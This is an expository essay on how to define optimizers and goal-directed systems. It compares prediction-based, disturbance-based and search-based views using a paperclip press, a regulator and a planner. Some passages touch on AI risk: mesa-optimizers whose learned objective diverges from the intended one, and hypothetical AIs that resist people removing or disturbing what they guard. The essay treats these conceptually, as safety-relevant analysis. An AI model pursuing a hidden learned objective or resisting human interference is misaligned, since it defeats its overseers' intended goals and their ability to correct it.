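Fernandez accepted Shah's argument but thought it missed a connection between goal-directedness and expected utility. He proposed that a system seems goal-directed to you if your best way of predicting it is to model it as maximizing expected utility, with a particular utility function and particular beliefs. He added that the details of expected utility may not matter much, and that something like preferences and a reasonably accurate model of the world would probably be enough.

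Fernandez distinguished two ways such a model could be better. It could save time, as when someone predicts a chess program's move by asking which move would help it win, instead of working through its code on paper. Or it could compress the behaviour, so that a shorter program can predict what the machine will do. Fernandez suggested that a system is goal-directed if the shortest such program works by modelling it as a maximizer.

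Suppose the press has a cycle of twelve movements. The mechanical program lists the twelve movements and repeats them. A program that models the press as a maximizer, using the trivial utility function, must include the same list to specify which actions score 1. It also needs a model of what each action leads to and a procedure for finding the best one, so it is longer than the mechanical program but predicts nothing more.

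The observer could try a shorter utility function, the number of paperclips. This predicts the press well until the wire runs out. A maximizer would then order more wire, or at least stop wasting power, but the press keeps running without any. The program therefore needs an exception for this case, another for a jammed roller, and so on. This is the overfitting that Alexander complained about in the case of the blue robot.

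For the planner, by contrast, the maximizer program is far shorter than a table of responses and makes the same predictions. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts about the factory affect the planner's choice, such as whether the wire is low or the new roller is in. A table with a response for each combination would have 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, lines, and each further fact would double its length. The maximizer program contains a model of the factory, a search through the available plans and an instruction to count paperclips. A new fact adds a few lines to the model.

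The test also works for the squiggle maximizer, even though nobody wrote a goal into its program. If assuming that it acts to maximize the number of molecular squiggles gives the shortest program that predicts the machine, then squiggles are its goal, whatever its makers intended.

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Fernandez replied that this makes only a limited difference, because a translator of fixed length can turn any program in one language into a program in another. The length of the shortest description therefore differs between two languages by at most a constant number of bits. That difference is unlikely to matter for the planner, with its million-line table, but when two descriptions are nearly the same length, the choice of language could decide which is shorter.

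### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a calculation. It calls a system a device if we describe it by a rule that links its inputs to its outputs, and an agent if we describe it by the function it optimizes. It then calculates how probable each description is, given what the system has done, rather than asking which of the two the system really is.

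Their observer starts by giving "agent" and "device" a probability of one half each. Each hypothesis is a mixture of many possible agents or devices, and assigns some probability to the behaviour that the observer then sees. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the system is an agent is

P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

where M_g is the probability that the agent mixture gave to the behaviour and M_d is the probability that the device mixture gave to it.

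To try this out, they built a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons, in which a triangle moves up, down, left or right. A device in this world sees only the cell in front of it and remembers only its last move. Six kinds of cell and four possible last moves make 24 situations, so there are 4²⁴ (about 280 trillion) fixed rules that assign a move to each situation. An agent's goal is to reach one of the four balloons, and it usually takes a best step towards that balloon but sometimes makes a mistake.

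Each result below is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that a mixture assigned to a path, so a lower number means a better description.

| Path of the triangle | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| In circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | agent |
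| Towards one balloon, then off to another | 64.5 | 30.3 | agent that may switch goals |
| At random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | device (92%) |

For the path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes "agent" about 940 times as probable as "device". The slow path to the blue balloon is also classed as an agent's, because a device would be unlikely to reach such a hard-to-reach place by reacting to walls. For the path that changes direction, the result depends on whether the observer allows agents to change goals. If it doesn't, the agent description scores 92.1 and the device description fits better. Neither description fits the random path well, but the observer still leans towards one because it has only those two to choose from.

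Orseau and colleagues also tried a path on which the triangle turns whenever it faces a wall. The rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right" explains this path better than a desire to avoid walls does, and the calculation favours describing the triangle as a device.

The experiments show that the comparison can be made exact and that it gives sensible answers in simple cases. But the experimenter steered the triangle, so nothing inside it chose a balloon, and the numbers describe only its path. The numbers also depend on how limited the devices are. A device that could remember where it was on the grid might have explained the trip to the magenta balloon much better.

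The paper discusses a deeper difficulty that arises if a device can be any program, including one that contains a planner and runs it. An agent can then be described as a device by adding only a fixed length, that of this "interpreter", to its description as an agent. This limits the advantage of the agent description, however long the observer watches. The paper suggests also counting the time a program needs to produce its predictions, which weakens this equivalence.

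AlphaGo is an example of a system toward which people are strongly inclined to take the intentional stance, even when it only reacts. Its policy network can play Go at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. On the prediction view, a machine can therefore have a goal without comparing any actions.

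### Predicting the result but not the path

In *Optimization*, a LessWrong encyclopedia entry he last edited in May 2026, Yudkowsky calls optimization a viewpoint we take on a process. We take it when we can easily predict features of the outcome by supposing that something forced them towards a target.

Yudkowsky's example is a game against the chess grandmaster Magnus Carlsen or the chess program Stockfish. You can't always predict their next move, because if you could, you would play as well as they do. But you can confidently predict that you will lose. With a ball rolling down a complicated mountain, you have to work out the path to find out where it will end up. You follow the steepest way down from each point, allowing for momentum, until the ball comes to rest in a pit. Assuming that the ball steers around pits to reach the bottom quickly wouldn't help. Yudkowsky concludes that it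 makes sense to regard Stockfish as more of an optimizer than the ball, even though someone could in principle know Stockfish in greater detail.

The press is like the ball in that we know its next movement, and we work out how many paperclips it will make by following its movements in order. We may not know whether the planner will order wire, replace a roller or change the speed of the line, and still expect a warehouse full of paperclips.

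Yudkowsky also measures how much optimization went into a result. If p is the chance of getting a result at least as good without any optimization, the result contains log₂(1/p) bits of optimization. If one random try in a million would do at least as well, the result contains 19.9 bits. If the planner finds the best of 1,024 otherwise equally likely plans, it contributes 10 bits. A paperclip from the press also scores very high compared with a random arrangement of steel atoms, but the score is evidence only that something optimized the paperclip, which in this case was the engineer.

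Yudkowsky also writes in the entry that an optimization process searches for actions and plans that it predicts will hit the target. AlphaGo's policy network, playing without search, would fit the part about predicting the machine but perhaps not the part about searching.

### Laptops that seem to want things

Shah replied to Fernandez that many people without technical training, including some of his own relatives, treat their laptops as though the laptops were pursuing goals. This may well be the best model of a laptop these people have. But that doesn't mean they should worry about their laptops taking over the world, so Shah thinks this kind of goal-directedness can't support an argument about the danger of AI.

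Someone in the same thread replied that the definition should also cover a mouse, which clearly has goals and isn't dangerous. A system's danger would depend on how powerful an optimizer it is according to our best model. That is a fair answer about danger, but under this definition the laptop still has a goal whenever its owner knows too little about computers.

Shah had already distinguished two meanings of this view in *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*. When we say that a system is best predicted by its goal, we may mean that we know too little about it to predict it any other way, even though the predictions are poor. People once explained rain and wind as the work of gods for this reason. Similarly, the owner who believes that his laptop wants to annoy him will not predict which program crashes next. Or we may mean that the goal yields accurate and precise predictions in new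 situations. For example, a chess player who believes that Stockfish wants to win will be right about nearly every game.

Fernandez's compression test fits the second meaning, since the shortest program that predicts the laptop stays the same however little its owner knows. But no general procedure can find the shortest program for a given behaviour. In practice we compare only the descriptions that people have thought of, so the result still depends on what we know. A claim that a machine has a goal can therefore be wrong, but we can later correct it, as people did with the wind.

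In 2021, after a forum user, jbkjr, had set out Dennett's view in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Shah also asked why the intentional stance reliably predicts a system, if that is what being an agent means. The planner's behaviour fits the goal of making paperclips because it counts them in advance and compares the totals. Stockfish's behaviour fits the goal of winning because it looks ahead for winning positions. Both explanations are facts about the inside of the machine, and a supporter of the prediction view has to admit that the definition doesn't supply them. It is less clear whether it needs to, since a doctor can define a fever by temperature and leave its causes to be discovered.

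### Reading the source code

Daniel Filan, another AI safety researcher, had raised a different difficulty in 2018. He worried that people might unknowingly train a program that does its own optimizing, and he wanted a definition that would let them find this out from the code before running it. A definition based on useful prediction can't do that. If an optimizer is a system that we can't usefully predict mechanically but can predict by assuming an objective, then it stops being an optimizer once we have its source code and can calculate what it will do. Filan also thought that a system that falls short of its objective in complicated ways should surely still count as an optimizer, even if its code makes the shortfalls easy to predict.

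A supporter can answer that having a machine's code doesn't make it easy to predict. Someone playing against Stockfish would gain little by working through its calculations by hand. Dennett made a related reply with his story of Martians who can predict people particle by particle. They foresee every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he places an order, but they don't see that countless other movements would have placed the same order. Similarly, the planner can order wire by phone or by email, and from any of several suppliers. Someone who has only traced its program through the phone call may not realise that it would have ordered the wire another way if it couldn't phone.

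This answer is less convincing for an engineer who can run a copy of the planner on a fast computer and see within a second what it will do. If "best" means quickest, she no longer needs to mention a goal, which implies that the planner lost its goal when she got the computer. That conclusion is unacceptable. If "best" means shortest, her computer makes no difference, because the program she runs consists of a model of the factory, a search through plans and a count of paperclips, and so still treats the planner as a maximizer. Filan's objection about source code therefore defeats the time-saving version of the view but not the compression version.

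It still doesn't give Filan the way to inspect a program that he wanted. One of Fernandez's commenters made the same complaint about proposed designs for advanced AI. To learn whether a design is best modelled as a maximizer, you would have to predict its behavior and compare that with the behavior of various maximizers. By then you could probably say directly whether it would deceive you.

### Whether goals exist only in the observer's map

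Some people draw a stronger conclusion. The first commenter in the 2019 exchange held that goals are part of how people picture the world, not part of the world itself. Similarly, jbkjr wrote that there is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent.

Gordon Seidoh Worley commented on that post that this is true of any claim that one thing "is" another. If so, it can't be a special reason to doubt that goals are real. Whether a lump of rock is a mountain also depends on how people use the word, but its slope is still real.

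The other participant in the 2019 exchange asked whether a map of the world and its agents wouldn't include goals. As that commenter had noted, people keep pursuing much the same ends when their circumstances change. A map without goals would have to record separately what a person does in each set of circumstances. It would be longer and no help in circumstances that nobody had recorded.

Orseau and colleagues say that their probability is subjective and depends on the observer's background knowledge. But once the observer has settled on the possible agents and devices, the triangle's path determines which description predicts it better. Someone who insisted that the triangle running in circles was heading for a balloon would make worse predictions than someone who didn't. So the commenter was right that descriptions in terms of goals come from observers, but wrong if he meant that a shift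 of perspective is enough to make a bottle cap as goal-directed as a person.

### What the view implies for the three machines

The press has no goal. Its twelve movements predict it perfectly, and a description in terms of paperclips is either longer or wrong.

The regulator is a borderline case, like the thermostat. Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance, and Orseau and colleagues explain that it is borderline because two descriptions of it are about equally simple. "Below the set temperature, start heating" treats it as a device, and "keep the temperature close to the setting" treats it as an agent. The regulator's rule for the wire feed and the goal of 100 paperclips a minute are also about equally simple. Someone who ascribes the goal must add that the regulator can only change the feed, or they will wrongly expect it to replace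 the worn roller. On this view, there may be no definite answer to whether the regulator has a goal, and it matters little which description we use.

On this view, the planner has a goal because we can predict its behavior far more briefly by supposing that it wants as many paperclips as possible than by listing its responses. The same is true of a lookup table of the planner's responses, because the two have the same policy and the shortest program that predicts one also predicts the other. Prediction alone therefore can't justify saying that the planner has a goal and the table doesn't.

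## The view that an optimizer reaches its target despite disturbance

On this view, a system optimizes if it tends to end up in the same small set of outcomes from many starting points, and gets back on course when something pushes it off. The view requires recovery from disturbance because an observer can invent a goal to fit anything a machine has already done, but will find it harder to invent one that still fits after somebody has interfered with the machine. We can tell whether a system optimizes in this sense without reading its program or assuming that it thinks.

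### Purpose as the correction of error

During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow did research for anti-aircraft artillery. They wrote *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943) with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The paper proposed studying machines and living things in the same way, by relating their outputs to their inputs without considering their internal structure.

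"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed towards some final condition, and says that not all machines are purposeful. A roulette wheel is designed to produce random results. A clock has a purpose that its maker gave it, but it doesn't move towards any final condition. A gun can serve a purpose, but it works just as well for shooting at random. A target-seeking torpedo is purposeful, because reaching the target is part of how it works.

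Such a torpedo relies on negative feedback, so its distance from the goal controls what it does next. Rosenblueth and colleagues reserved the word "teleological" for behaviour of this kind. Because the torpedo responds to its present error, this usage avoids the problem that had made people distrust the word, which was that it seemed to make a future event the cause of an earlier one.

The regulator works this way too. Suppose that once a minute it measures its error e, the difference between the current rate and 100 paperclips a minute, and changes the rate by k times that error in the opposite direction. The next error is then

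(1 − k) × e

With k = 0.5, the rate goes from 94 to 97, 98.5 and 99.25. With k = 2.5, it swings more and more widely, from 94 to 109, 86.5 and 120.25. The 1943 paper describes the same problem in a machine that chases a moving light and turns too sharply. It notes that the machine closely resembles patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain. When these patients lift a glass of water to their mouth, their hand swings more and more widely until the water spills.

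The paper further divides feedback behaviour by whether it involves prediction. An amoeba follows whatever it is reacting to, whereas a cat runs towards where the mouse will be. The regulator is like the amoeba and the planner is like the cat. Both are purposeful, but prediction makes the planner more effective.

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked this account in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). The 1943 paper had defined behaviour as any change of a thing with respect to its surroundings, and Taylor noted that a still object would then be behaving whenever other things moved around it. His more serious objection was that it is hard to identify the goal of a lifeless process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. If each paperclip takes ten centimetres of wire, a regulator that holds production at 100 paperclips a minute also holds wire consumption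 at ten metres a minute. Perhaps we call paperclips its target only because we want paperclips.

In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener replied that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their earlier paper. They also revised their classification to include passive purposeful behaviour, such as the movement of a compass (Nahas 2025, *Organisms as Agents*). This does little to answer Taylor, since few people would say that a compass needle has a goal.

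Disturbing the regulator gives a better answer. If someone changes the design so that each paperclip takes twelve centimetres of wire, the regulator will still make 100 a minute, using twelve metres of wire. Wire consumption was therefore not its target. But if a fault makes the counter register every paperclip twice, the regulator will settle at 50 paperclips a minute, with the counter reading 100, so it holds the reading steady rather than the output. Taylor was partly right. Disturbances can narrow down a machine's target without appeal to human purposes, but the target they reveal may differ from the one we would have named.

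Nahas objects more broadly that a goal must originate in an agent to whom we can ascribe it. He thinks self-regulating machines lack the essential feature of regulation in living things, which is that it keeps the organism alive. The regulator would hold its rate just as well if doing so wore it out. Someone who agrees with Nahas can still accept that the regulator has a target but deny that this is enough for it to have a goal.

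### How unlikely the result is

Yudkowsky's measure in bits depends only on how unlikely it is that chance would produce a result at least as good. Suppose the factory has ten two-way switches, with 1,024 possible settings. The best setting scores 10 bits, the same as the best of 1,024 plans. The fourth-best setting scores 8 bits, because a random setting has a 1 in 256 chance of being at least as good.

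The number of bits depends on how we rank the settings. According to *Optimization*, a solution is good relative to a preference ordering. The best setting for making paperclips may be the worst for saving electricity, and in that case it would score zero bits when ranked by electricity saved, because every random setting does at least as well.

Suppose we find the factory's switches at the best setting for paperclips. The planner may have compared all 1,024 settings that morning, or the engineer may have compared them years ago and welded the press's switches in place. The result is worth 10 bits in both cases, so we can't tell from it which machine we have. We would learn more by changing the wire so that a different setting becomes best. The planner can then find the new setting and score 10 bits again, while the press stays at the old one.

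### What would be lower without the system

Under a third definition, a system optimizes a quantity if that quantity is much higher than it would be if the system didn't exist or acted randomly. Filan gave two counterexamples to this definition in 2018.

One of Filan's examples is the bottle cap, which he credits to the AI researcher Abram Demski. Without the cap, the water would evaporate or spill, so the cap keeps much more water in the bottle. But the cap is only a rigid object, designed by someone who wanted the water to stay in. Filan admitted that this example is not very compelling, because a defender of the view could require an optimizer to be hard to describe in simpler terms, and "a rigid object of this shape" describes the cap very well.

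This defence does not work against Filan's other counterexample, his liver. His liver is complicated, and if it stopped working he would die and earn nothing. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything it could do to make his bank balance much higher. So it passes the test, but it is plainly not optimizing his bank balance. It breaks down waste products, makes proteins and helps with digestion. Making a large and complicated contribution to an outcome is therefore not enough to count as optimizing it.

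A commenter suggested that the cap and the liver are both "downstream" of an optimizer, since a designer made one and evolution made the other. Filan replied that the proposed definition of "downstream" would make the Earth's crust downstream of an optimizer of the number of Holiday Inns.

Filan later described a counterexample in the opposite direction in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*. In it, he is playing Go and thinking hard about which moves would help him win. Unknown to him, the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him and will take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing really badly. Suppose Filan has a 60% chance of winning and Shin would have a 99% chance. Removing Filan would raise his side's chances by 39 percentage points, so according to the definition he isn't optimizing for a win, though he obviously is. Making an outcome more likely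 than it would otherwise have been is therefore not necessary for optimizing it either.

The example copies a well-known thought experiment about moral responsibility. Alice decides to shoot Bob and does so. She doesn't know that a chip in her brain would have forced her to shoot him if she had decided not to. Most people hold her responsible, although she couldn't have avoided shooting him.

Someone replied that if Filan really wanted his side to win, he should have let Shin play, so he did fall short of that goal. Perhaps he was optimizing for winning by himself. But the same person saw a problem with this reply, because Filan didn't know that Shin was there. They imagined a woman whose captors have convinced her, with a lifetime of faked evidence, that pressing a button creates beautiful paintings, when it actually destroys them. She presses it regularly because she loves paintings. If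 we only compare the world with her to a world without her, we will conclude that she wants paintings destroyed. To avoid this, we also have to consider what she believes.

### Flint's optimizing system

Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* (2020) turns the disturbance view into a definition. It has four parts.

Flint calls a system an optimizing system if it tends to move towards a target set of arrangements from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so after perturbations. A perturbation is a change that someone or something makes to the system along the way. The configuration space is the set of all the ways the system could be arranged, and the target set is a small part of it.

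His first example is a program that calculates the square root of two. It looks for the number x that makes (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it works out the slope of this function, which is 4x(x² − 2), and moves its estimate a little way downhill. If it moves by a twentieth of the slope each time, the rule is

new x = x − 0.05 × 4x(x² − 2)

Starting from 1, the program's estimates are 1.2, 1.334, 1.393 and 1.410, approaching 1.414. Suppose somebody pauses the program and replaces 1.410 with 2. The slope at 2 is 16, so the program subtracts 0.8, returns to 1.2, and approaches 1.414 again. If it runs long enough, it will give exactly the same answer as if nobody had touched it. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if someone overwrote an important number.

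The basin excludes some of the numbers the variable can hold, although Flint includes them all. If the estimate is 0, the slope is zero and the estimate never changes. If someone overwrites the estimate with 3, this version of the program jumps to −1.2 and then settles on −1.414, the other number whose square is two. These exceptions don't undermine the definition, because Flint himself says that every basin has an edge beyond which the system no longer moves towards its target.

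One reviewer pointed out that the perturbation condition is strictly redundant. A basin is the set of states from which the system reaches the target, so a system pushed to another state in its basin will still get there. This is correct, but perturbing the system is a useful test, since that is often how we discover the basin. It also helps us notice things we may have left out of the configuration space, such as the computer's power supply.

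The definition also covers people. Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, materials and a blueprint. If somebody sneaks in at night and removes a wall, the builders put up another one the next day. Rolling billiard balls and satellites are not optimizing systems. The balls come to rest in a different arrangement if someone moves one while they are rolling, and a satellite that gets a push stays in its new orbit.

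Flint's definition applies to a whole system, such as the builders and the house together, or the computer and the number it stores. He doesn't assume that one part of the system optimizes another. We can divide a robot and the vase it moves in this way, but Flint sees no such division in a tree, which grows towards its full size from a seed or a sapling and may grow a new trunk if someone cuts it down.

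He uses this to address Filan's examples. The bottle, cap and water are not an optimizing system, because the basin is no larger than the target. The water starts inside the bottle and stays there. If someone puts a water molecule outside, it has no tendency to go back in.

Flint treats the liver as part of a larger system, made up of a person trying to make money and the economy around them. This is an optimizing system because the person will overcome a variety of obstacles to get a higher bank balance. The liver is a necessary part of it, but Flint thinks there is in general no answer to whether a particular part is doing the optimizing, just as there is no answer to whether the planet or the star is "doing the orbiting". He would therefore ask whether the whole system is optimizing instead of whether the liver is an optimizer.

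That works well for the liver but is less satisfying for the game of Go. Filan thinks Flint's definition gives the right answer there, though perhaps only if his opponent is weaker than he is. His side tends to win from many positions. But with Shin standing behind him, it would also tend to win if Filan placed stones at random, because Shin would take over. Flint's definition treats Filan, Shin and the board as one system, so it doesn't distinguish between Filan thinking hard and Filan playing at random. To tell which he is doing, we would have to remove Shin or examine how Filan is choosing his moves. Filan would prefer a definition that refers to a system's internal workings.

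### Balls, metal bars and useless switches

A ball in a valley meets Flint's definition. Wherever we put it on the slopes, it rolls to the bottom, even if we push it on the way. Many people find this absurd, since gravity alone brings the ball to the bottom.

Flint accepts the result and treats optimization as a matter of degree. The ball recovers from a change of position or speed, but a barrier built across the slope stops it. A robot tasked with getting the ball to the bottom can lift it over the barrier. The system with the robot can recover from many more kinds of disturbance, so it optimizes more strongly. *Defining optimization*, a research group's page on the problem, also accepts that anything that settles into a stable state in this way is an optimizer, and suggests that agents are the more interesting cases. It adds that there is still no generally accepted formal definition.

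A metal bar is a harder case. If we heat either end or the middle and then leave the bar alone, the heat spreads until the temperature is the same throughout. There are many uneven patterns of temperature and few even ones, so the bar seems to have a large basin and a small target.

Flint's discussion of the universe as a whole suggests a reply. The universe is moving towards maximum disorder, but nearly all possible arrangements are disordered, so the target is not small. He concludes that the universe is not an optimizing system, or at most an extremely weak one. We could say the same about the bar. Suppose, for simplicity, that it holds 100 separate units of heat, each in either the left half or the right half. The number of units on the left can be anything from 0 to 100, and only 21 of these 101 possibilities are between 40 and 60. But about 96% of the ways of placing the individual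 units put between 40 and 60 on the left. In a real bar, with vastly more units, nearly every arrangement is close to even.

But this reply also excludes the ball. As the ball comes to rest it warms the ground slightly, and that heat can spread among the atoms in an enormous number of ways. One of Flint's critics made the point generally. Entropy, a measure of how many ways a system's atoms could be arranged, doesn't decrease in a closed system. So if we count every atom, the target set is never smaller than the basin, and nothing in a sealed box, including a growing mushroom, is an optimizing system. We can count the ball and the mushroom as optimizing systems only if we describe them more coarsely, for instance by the ball's position. But then we can describe the bar by its temperatures, and it qualifies too. It seems better to accept the bar as a very weak optimizer.

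This shows how much depends on the choice of configuration space, and another critic showed that this choice is easy to abuse. If we fit the press with ten unconnected switches and a spring that turns them all off after every cycle, the switches can start in any of 1,024 combinations but always finish in the same one. This makes the basin 1,024 times as large without enlarging the target, so the press now looks like a much stronger optimizer.

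The critic suggested requiring the simplest configuration space that describes the system, which would rule out the switches. But people can disagree about which description is simplest, and the critic doubted that this disagreement is bounded, as it is for program lengths. So two people can disagree about how strongly a system optimizes because they have described it differently. If they agree on a description, they can settle any remaining disagreement by experiment.

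### Solving a problem in one step

Suppose a production line makes 60s − s² paperclips an hour when it runs at speed s. A program could find the best speed by trying a value and improving it repeatedly. It could also use calculus to find where the slope, 60 − 2s, is zero, which gives s = 30 in one step.

Both programs solve an optimization problem, but only the first recovers if someone overwrites its current value of s. The second has no current value to correct, so if someone changes the 60 to 40 during its calculation, it returns the wrong answer, 20, without detecting the error. A commenter objected to Flint's definition by citing solvers like this one, which are ordinarily called optimizers.

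Flint granted that his definition departs from ordinary usage here. He pointed out that one-step methods are rarer in practice than they seem, because even the quadratic formula needs a square root, which computers usually find by repeatedly improving an estimate. But his main answer was that he was interested in processes that keep driving the world towards a target, and that "optimizing system" might not be quite the right name for them.

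Someone else argued that the one-step solver does fit the definition. Whatever number the computer's memory held at the start, it holds the right answer at the end, so there is a large basin and a small target. The commenter who had raised the objection replied that this would be true of any program that produces an output.

The planner is closer to the one-step solver than to the square-root program. If someone overwrites one of its predictions just before it picks a plan, it may choose a bad one, and nothing in that calculation will correct the mistake. On Flint's definition, the planner and its factory form an optimizing system because the planner keeps making new plans as conditions change, and these plans restore production. A planner that made one excellent plan, carried it out without adjusting it and shut down would not qualify, even if it had compared the alternatives carefully.

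### Goals without a target set

Some goals involve keeping things as they are. One commenter described a highly capable AI that wants a chess set to stay in a certain position for as long as possible, and loses interest once anyone disturbs the set. The AI's target is the same as its basin, as with the bottle cap, so Flint's definition excludes it.

A reply to Filan's post suggests a solution, using the example of a superintelligent bottle cap that has its own manufacturing equipment and is dedicated to staying on its bottle. It would stay on in far more circumstances than an ordinary cap, including some in which people were doing their best to remove it. So for the chess set, we should include the threats in the configuration space. The basin then contains situations in which a child is reaching for the pieces, and the target contains situations in which the pieces are in place and the child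 has gone away. The AI moves the system from the basin to the target, which an ordinary table supporting the chess set would not do.

Other goals have no end point. Someone who wants to travel as fast as possible will always try to go faster, so there is no set of states in which they have reached their goal. The paperclip maximizer has a goal of this kind, because one more paperclip is always better. Flint had noticed the same about the bank balance, which has no upper limit.

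Several commenters proposed replacing the target set with a utility function, so that a system optimizes if it keeps moving towards higher utility despite disturbance. This fits the paperclip maximizer much better. It also rules out the trivial utility functions that make a twitching robot a perfect maximizer, provided the observer has to choose the function before the disturbance. If somebody claims that the robot's goal is to twitch left, right and left again, we can hold its arm still during the second twitch and see whether it makes up for the missed movement.

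### Disturbing the three machines

On this view, the press, the regulator and the planner differ in how they respond when the wire slips and production slows, when the supplier stops delivering, and when the power fails.

| | Press | Regulator | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wire slips | carries on at the lower rate | speeds up the feed until the rate is back at 100 | chooses the repair or speed with the highest predicted yield |
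| The supplier stops delivering | bends air when the wire runs out | runs the feed faster, with no effect | orders from another supplier |
| The power fails | stops, then continues its cycle when the power returns | stops, then returns to 100 when the power returns | stops, unless it has already installed a generator |

The table assumes that the planner's world model covers suppliers and generators, and that it can place orders.

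On this view, even the press is a weak optimizer, comparable to the ball in the valley. If someone takes a handful of paperclips from its tray, it keeps running until the tray is full again, as long as there is wire. The regulator also recovers from slipping wire and worn rollers, but only when changing the feed is enough to fix the problem. The planner recovers from the most kinds of disturbance and the largest ones, and it can prepare for some of them in advance. It is the strongest optimizer of the three, though a lookup table containing all its responses would handle these disturbances equally well.

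The order can change if we disturb the machines themselves. Flint points out that adding a robot to the ball and valley adds new ways for the system to fail, because changing a single bit in the robot's memory might stop it working. The planner has the same weakness, and a small change to its program might even give it a different target. If the press's movements come from gears and cams, it has no program in memory to corrupt, so it may well survive tampering that would disable the planner.

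Even if the machines are optimizing systems, they may not have goals, because Flint counts goal-directed agents as a smaller class within optimizing systems. He includes a robot with the goal of moving a ball in that class but excludes a tree, which has no separate optimizing part. A commenter doubted that this lack had much to do with whether the tree was an agent. Having a separate optimizing part also wouldn't distinguish the regulator from the planner, since both are separate from the wire they act on.

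## The view that an optimizer compares possible actions and chooses

On this view, whether a machine is an optimizer depends on how it arrives at its actions, so watching its behavior can't settle the question. The planner is an optimizer because it scores several plans and carries out the best one. A lookup table of the planner's responses would behave the same way, but it isn't an optimizer because it doesn't compare plans.

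Filan wanted to recognise an optimizer from its code, before anyone runs it, which is a reason to look inside the system. He thought this was already possible in some cases. For example, he could see from the algorithm for gradient ascent, which repeatedly moves an estimate uphill, that each step improves the objective a little.

### The definition of 2019

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the best-known definition of this kind. Under this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of candidates for those that score high on some objective function that is "explicitly represented within the system".

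"Internally" means the search must happen in the machine itself. The engineer who tried fifty bending sequences was searching, but the press wasn't. Training a neural network is also a search, through possible settings of the network's adjustable numbers, so the training procedure is an optimizer whether or not the network is. Hubinger and colleagues call the training procedure the base optimizer. If the trained network also searches, they call it a mesa-optimizer, from the Greek for "below".

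The word "searches" excludes the regulator, which calculates a single correction. Like Flint's definition, it also seems to exclude the program that finds the best speed by calculus, since that program calculates only one speed.

The candidates can be actions, outputs, policies, plans, strategies or something similar. A program that looks for the shortest route on a map is an optimizer even if it never travels the route. The chosen candidate only has to "score high", so a planner that only has time to check fifty of a thousand plans is still an optimizer.

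The last clause requires the objective to be in the system. Hubinger and colleagues contrast the objective a mesa-optimizer uses in its search with its "behavioural objective", the one its behaviour appears to optimize. Even a brick arguably has a behavioural objective, to do whatever it does, but it doesn't use any objective.

Their example of a mismatch is an agent that learns to find doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. It might have learned to look for doors or for red things. Both objectives lead to the same moves during training, so nobody could tell them apart by watching. They lead to different moves in a maze with blue doors and other objects that are red. If the agent searches for routes to red things, reaching red things was already its objective during training.

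### Three plans and a change of objective

One morning the wire is low and the press's feeder is worn. The planner predicts 1,000 paperclips if it runs the press straight away, 1,500 if it buys wire first and 1,800 if it repairs the feeder first, so it repairs the feeder.

Suppose the factory has a staple machine that uses the same wire, and the planner's world model includes this machine. An engineer then replaces "paperclips" with "staples" in the planner's objective.

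| Plan | Predicted paperclips | Predicted staples |
|---|---|---|
| Run the press | 1,000 | 400 |
| Buy wire first | 1,500 | 2,000 |
| Repair the feeder first | 1,800 | 100 |

Repairing the feeder is now the worst plan, because the press would use up wire that could become staples. The planner buys wire instead, using the same world model, search and list of plans as before.

The engineer can't do this with the press. The word "paperclips" may appear in a note beside the code, but changing the note doesn't change any of the twelve movements. To make the press produce staples, the engineer would have to write new movements.

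Russell and Norvig (1995) make the same contrast in their standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence*, using an automated taxi. A reflex agent drives by rules such as "if the car in front brakes, brake". Its rules about where to turn work for only one destination, so a designer must replace them all to send it somewhere else. A goal-based agent combines a destination with information about the results of its actions, so the designer only has to change the destination. If it starts to rain, the goal-based agent can update its information about how well its brakes work, which changes all the relevant behaviour, while the designer of the reflex agent would have to rewrite many rules.

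*The ground of optimization* calls this property retargetability: a system has it if a microscopic change could give the system a different target. Changing a few memory registers can make a robot carry a vase to a different place, but no such change will make a ball roll to a different part of a valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genetic code in all its cells at once.

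Retargeting is attractive as the mark of an optimizer because it locates the goal in a particular part of the system. If changing that part of the planner redirects everything it does, and we can predict the new behaviour from the new objective, then the goal is hardly just our interpretation of the planner. Retargeting also shows that the planner can use its information about wire and feeders for more than one goal.

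But a machine can be easy to retarget without searching. Someone can reset the regulator from 100 paperclips a minute to 50, and it still doesn't compare possible actions. The planner does search, but retargeting it to staples may fail. If its world model doesn't cover staples, the new objective may give every plan a score of zero, leaving the planner no basis for choosing among them. Easy retargeting is therefore good evidence that a machine stores its target separately from its other machinery, but weaker evidence that it searches.

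### Selection and control

Demski thought that the 2019 definition covered only one of two things that people call optimization, which he distinguishes in *Selection vs Control* (2019). A selection process can try out candidates, learn how good each one is and discard the bad ones, and only its final output matters. A control process gets one attempt. A heat-seeking missile, for example, has to correct its course in flight using what its sensors pick up, and each turn affects where it can go next.

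Thermostats and plants are controllers too. Demski compares plants to very complex thermostats because they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings without any apparent target stored inside them. A guided missile may have a simple model of where its target is, but if it calculates its course by formula, it isn't an optimizer under the 2019 definition, despite having both a world model and a represented objective. Demski thought that things become "agent-like" somewhere before they start to search, but didn't claim that there was one true distinction.

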